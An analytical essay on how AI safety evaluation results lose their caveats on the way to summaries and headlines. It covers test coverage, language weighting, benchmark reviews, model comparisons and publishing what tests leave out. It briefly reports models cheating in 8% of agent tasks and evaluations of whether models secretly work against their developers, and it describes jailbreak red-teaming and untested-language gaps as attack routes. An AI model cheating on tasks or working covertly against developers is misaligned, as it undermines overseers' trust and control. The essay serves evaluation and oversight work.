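Most people who hear about a safety test never read its description. They see a summary, a product announcement or a news story, and details get lost at each step. Anthropic's November 2026 guidance, *Building strong safety evaluations*, explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor," it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built." People who hear only the claim will probably think it means more.

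### From one answer to a news story

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives enough detail to trace a single answer to a general safety claim. The table starts with the answer about drug injections that Anthropic graded as harmful.

| Level | What Anthropic reports | What readers can't see at this level |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model declines to name an injection dose, then explains how to make an injection safer | – |
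| Policy area | Illegal substances account for most of the gap to Opus 5 | The score for this area |
| Overall score | 94.67% harmless on the API, 99.53% on claude.ai | Differences between the 16 areas and the seven languages |
| Executive summary | Undesirable answers "somewhat more often than recent Claude models" | Both percentages, the languages, and the fact that the tests ran without production filters |

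The summary is still fairly candid. Anthropic calls the results "mixed", says the system prompt improves them, and admits that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also keeps the word "inconclusive" for its manipulation test.

The summary leaves out other limits. In it, Anthropic writes that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations, "with some differences", but doesn't say until page 63 that these include worse results on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. In the summary, Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which someone could take to mean that the safeguards always held. Anthropic reserves this term for jailbreaks that are easy to find and use, work on many tasks, and make an attacker much more capable. It adds in the detailed section that it doesn't expect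 its filters to be perfectly robust.

Even the detailed text can be more reassuring than the numbers beside it. Anthropic writes that the model "performed comparably" to Mythos 5 on single requests about disordered eating. But without a system prompt, the share of harmful answers doubled from 2.12% to 4.31%, more than the margins of error can easily explain. The description is fair for claude.ai, where the share was 0.57%, compared with 0.36% for Fable 5.

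Announcements are shorter and make broader claims. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it had made the model safe for general use. It explained in the same post that the model's hacking abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards, and that an older model would answer some queries instead. These safeguards are a good reason to worry less about cyberattacks, but they provide little evidence about how the model treats a user with an eating disorder.

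Journalists don't always drop the limits. The headline of Tech Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as "Gated by Safeguards", and the description below it mentions that risky questions about cybersecurity and biology are rerouted. Huo's NPR story, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), reported doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of the evaluators. Two stories can't show what most coverage is like. The clearest case of a dropped limit is still HireVue's press release, which called the audited product representative although the auditor had warned that it might not be.

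### How much the untested part can matter

Suppose a test covers a share *c* of a system's real use. If the system fails at rate *r* in that share and at an unknown rate *u* in the rest, its overall failure rate is *c*·*r* + (1 − *c*)·*u*. Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between *c*·*r* and *c*·*r* + (1 − *c*). The table shows this range for a measured failure rate of 0.5%.

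| Share of use covered | Lowest possible overall rate | Highest possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25% | 50.25% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 10.45% |
| 99% | 0.495% | 1.495% |

With 90% coverage, a developer that fixed every failure in the tested part would lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate only from 10.45% to 10%. Raising coverage to 95% at the same measured failure rate would instead lower the limit to about 5.5%.

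The upper limit is very pessimistic, because it assumes that the system fails every time in untested uses. If it fails there ten times as often as in tested uses, the overall rate is 0.95%, about twice the measured one. But the test doesn't show whether ten is the right multiple. The calculation also assumes that test requests resemble real requests within the tested uses, which isn't true of tests like OpenAI's that deliberately use difficult conversations.

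There is some evidence that results on one test predict results on others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model that does well on one test of refusals will therefore probably do well on a similar one, and developers may not need a separate test for every harm.

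This helps only with harms that resemble the tested ones. The eight benchmarks can't show whether a model that refuses strictly also avoids flattering its users, unless one of them measures flattery. An overall score can also hide a decline in one of the three traits. If a new model gains six points on refusals, loses three on truthfulness and stays the same on the third trait, its average rises by one point, and a developer could call it safer although it misleads people more often.

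### Three failure rates from one experiment

An overall score also depends on how much each group of users counts. In a small test of a Llama model in six languages, Gaikwad found no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other languages (9.3%). These results support at least three different overall failure rates.

| Weighting | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
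|---|---|---|
| English only | 0 / 75 | 0% |
| All six languages equally | 35 / 450 | 7.8% |
| 80% English, 20% the others (assumed) | 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 9.3% | 1.9% |

All three calculations are correct. The first describes a service that people use only in English, and the third describes the average request on a mostly English service. A company that wants to know how well its product works for the average user should weight results by traffic, but then small groups barely affect the total. If Yoruba made up 0.1% of requests, failing all of them would raise the overall failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

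The 0% for English is also less certain than it looks. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would get through 75 independent requests without a failure about one time in 20 (0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05). Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true rate after *n* tries without a failure could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 4% here. Gaikwad calculates his margins of error with a slightly more cautious method, which would give about 4.9%. If the English rate were 4%, the rate for the mostly English service would be 5.1% instead of 1.9%.

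### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks that the designers defined in advance, usually with fixed requests. Another 33 test for new forms of expected problems, and only two test for problems nobody had foreseen.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 198 (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. A warning that no test can guarantee safety applies to every benchmark, so it doesn't help a reader judge a particular one. A statement that a benchmark contains no long conversations would be more useful, especially since 143 rely on single exchanges.

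Most benchmarks also treat all failures alike. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels.

The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative. The review covers benchmarks rather than system cards, where developers may explain more. But developers use public benchmarks in their cards, and a limit that a benchmark's designers never wrote down is easy to miss.

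### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Yu and colleagues propose a way to connect benchmark scores to real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that the model refuses. Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the same category. The researchers took this figure from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. If a model refuses 90% of requests in a category that makes up 1% of real use, about one real request in 1,000 gets a harmful answer.

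The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Two of the four results in its main table don't follow from the formula.

| Category | Refusal rate in the table | Prevalence | Result in the table | Recomputed from the table | Recomputed with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
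| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.009. The paper's appendix shows that the discrepancy arises because the main table swaps these two categories' refusal rates and results but leaves their prevalences in place. The last column gives the correct figures.

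The mistake changes which category looks worst. In their main text, Yu and colleagues use violence as their example of a frequent problem, but harmful answers about sexual content are almost ten times as common. Their general point still holds, because refusal rates between 81% and 98% lead to frequencies that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests, and that WildChat's users resemble other chatbot users. It also leaves out severity. By frequency alone, self-harm would be the last of the four categories to work on. A developer that puts it ahead of sexual content is assuming that a bad answer about self-harm is more than about 1,000 times as harmful as one about sexual content, or that it is much easier to prevent.

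Yu and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying by severity as well. They try this for copyright violations, to which US courts already assign a dollar value. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of the copyright requests in one benchmark. To turn this into a yearly cost for a platform with 1,000 daily users, the researchers also had to estimate how many requests the platform gets, how common copyright requests are, how often a violation leads to legal action, and the size of a typical court award. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. Of the five numbers, only the failure rate came from a safety test, and for most other harms no court has set a dollar value.

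The researchers' own benchmark on teenagers' mental health shows how much the number of users affects estimated harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated total harm was about 14 times as high for Sol because ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers. Per conversation, Sol's estimated harm was about a third lower. The rate per conversation is more useful to a family choosing a chatbot, while the total is more useful to a health official deciding which company to call first. Both estimates are rough because they rely on assumed usage and on a grading model whose grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 checked answers.

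### Whether a new model is safer than the last one

Comparing two models on the same test may avoid many of these problems, but the result depends on which of several earlier models the developer chooses. In Anthropic's broadest test of alignment, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic names all three in its summary, so readers can see how the choice affects the result.

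Some differences are too small to interpret. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 54% for Mythos 5. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, scored 58%. Each score has a margin of error of 14 points. The four-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presumably arose by chance, so Fable 5.1's six-point gain over Mythos 5 is weak evidence of progress.

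Small declines can also add up. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 performed "comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" on harmful requests, wellbeing, child safety and bias. In September, it made similar comparisons between the new model and Mythos 5. On longer conversations about child safety, again without a system prompt, Mythos 5 scored 89%, Opus 5 86% and Fable 5.1 84%. These differences are within the margin of error, as Anthropic says, so they neither show a decline nor rule one out. A slow decline would be easier to see if each new model were tested against the same earlier model, and with four times as many conversations, which would halve the margin of error.

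Developers also change the tests, in three ways.

*Developers retire tests.* Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a hacking test, because models had become too good at it. A test that every model passes can't rank them, but removing it can distort an average. Suppose the old model scored 99% on an easy safety test and 80% on a hard one, for an average of 89.5%. If the developer retires the easy test and the new model scores 82% on the hard one, the new model's average is lower even though it did better on the hard test. Once a test is retired, nobody will notice if a later model would fail it, so developers should occasionally rerun retired safety tests.

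Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations with a stricter one, so scores on the two aren't comparable. Only running the old model on the new test can show whether anything changed from one model to the next.

One of Anthropic's tests lets an automated attacker send a protected model up to 400 messages to try to get help with hacking. For the September card, the company removed two tasks, added seven, and upgraded the model that checks for cheating, then ran the revised test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This is the right approach because all four models faced the same tasks, although the new scores can't be compared with those in older cards.

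Even when the questions stay the same, smaller differences in how models are tested can remain. On *BBQ*, Anthropic turns extended reasoning off for models that allow this and leaves it on for those that don't, such as Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's lead could come from the extra reasoning. On the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, each model judges whether its own attacks used the intended flaw, so a comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 involves different judges.

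A model can be safer per conversation and still cause more harm in total. If the failure rate falls by half and use triples, total failures rise by 50%.

### Publishing what a test leaves out

Developers have long known that tests support weaker conclusions than people assume. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many test suites were limited as indicators of a model's capabilities or safety. Another general warning probably wouldn't change much, so the better proposals are requests for specific information.

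Gaikwad wants everyone who releases a benchmark to state which languages, legal systems and settings it does and doesn't represent. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by government AI institutes and offices, asks evaluators to share enough information for others to understand their results and use them responsibly.

Nobody can list everything a test leaves out, but a developer could list three kinds of omissions that readers are likely to care about: languages, users and settings that the product supports but the test doesn't cover; harms that an earlier version of the test covered but this one doesn't; and harms that the evaluators considered and rejected. For Fable 5.1's main test of harmful requests, the first kind would include widely used languages such as Portuguese, Indonesian and Dutch. Anthropic mentions on page 11 of the card that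 the model's output quality varies by language, but it doesn't connect this to the safety scores on page 60.

The reasons for leaving something out of an evaluation matter as much as the list of what was left out. If Anthropic left out Portuguese because it expects the same results as in French, an outside researcher can test that expectation. If the reason is cost, a foundation or a Brazilian university might offer to pay.

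### Separate results for separate groups

Publishing separate scores would prevent a good average from hiding a bad result. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 78 models. In November, it reported that attackers broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards in 5.7% of single attempts on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons, and that the model cheated in 8.0% of ordinary agent tasks. An average of these three rates would be hard to interpret because the first two measure resistance to attackers and the third measures the model's own conduct.

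The main difficulty is sample size. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. To measure a failure rate of 5% to within two percentage points, evaluators need about 460 requests per combination, or more than 51,000 in total. Even then, a few combinations would look unusually bad by chance. A less demanding option is to publish 23 scores from the existing results, one for each area and one for each language, with margins of error. This would show whether a model does badly in Hindi or on illegal substances, though it could miss a problem that occurs only when people ask about drugs in Hindi.

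With better statistics, a developer could test a model with fewer questions and spend the savings on languages and harms it has never tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of their benchmarks, which would cut the cost of those tests by 97% to 99%. But ten questions can estimate only the overall score, so they wouldn't reveal a failure in one small category.

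### Claims that match the test

The simplest remedy is to claim only what the test measured. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any evaluation what it measured and which claims the result supports. In one of her examples, a model finds errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. The test may be a good one, and the result is evidence of that ability, but it doesn't directly show that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

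Some general claims about Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 could be narrowed like this:

| General claim | Claim that the September card supports |
|---|---|
| It is safe for general use | On claude.ai, it gave no harmful help in 99.53% of test requests in seven languages |
| Nobody can get around its cybersecurity safeguards | One testing company found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours and 6,500 requests |
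| It is free of bias | It correctly answered all the ambiguous questions in a test of stereotypes common in the US |

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant program, asks researchers to state precisely what they measure, note gaps in the evidence, and count unnecessary refusals as failures.

Narrow claims are also easier to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to confirm or refute developers' claims about the risk that models secretly work against their developers. Cotra is right that companies' current claims are too vague for this, so evaluators could ask for more precise ones before starting work. The company would also need to publish what its claims leave out, so that it couldn't avoid a difficult question by making no claim about it.

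Critics of hedging have pointed out that a very narrow claim can be useless to someone who has to make a decision. If a school wants to use Claude in Portuguese, the developer could give its best estimate and label it as one, for example by writing that it expects similar results because French and English scores were nearly equal. The school could then decide whether that is good enough.

### Whether disclosure would help or do harm

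Most users probably don't read lists of exclusions, especially at the end of a card of more than 200 pages. Developers could put the two or three most important exclusions next to the overall score, where a journalist would see them. A list can also help people who never read it. Because the auditor had published the limits of its audit, critics could show that HireVue's press release was misleading. A competitor, regulator or researcher could use an AI developer's list in the same way.

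A company that lists its gaps may also look worse than one that doesn't. Common reporting rules would reduce this problem. Some companies could also add shallow tests, such as ten machine-translated questions in each of 100 languages, to shorten the list. Publishing the number of questions behind each score would make such tests easier to spot.

The more serious objection is that publishing exclusions could help attackers. Anthropic redacts its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections, though all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the complete version. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives outside evaluators such as METR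 deep access, and they publish their evidence and conclusions.

Developers have a good reason to keep some exclusions private. If a developer announced that it had never tested its bioweapons safeguards in Zulu, someone might try Zulu first. Secrecy offers limited protection, since an attacker can try a dozen languages in an afternoon, but even a short delay could matter for a harm this severe. The developer could tell its outside evaluators which languages it left out and say publicly only that it left some out.

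The same reasoning doesn't apply to most everyday harms. A criminal gains very little from learning that a company hasn't tested for bias against older job applicants or for bad advice in Portuguese to depressed teenagers. Employers, schools and parents would benefit from knowing. Developers could therefore publish exclusions by default and withhold one only if publishing it would make a deliberate attack easier. Gray Swan similarly publishes its results but keeps its test questions private, though it does so to prevent developers from training their models on them.
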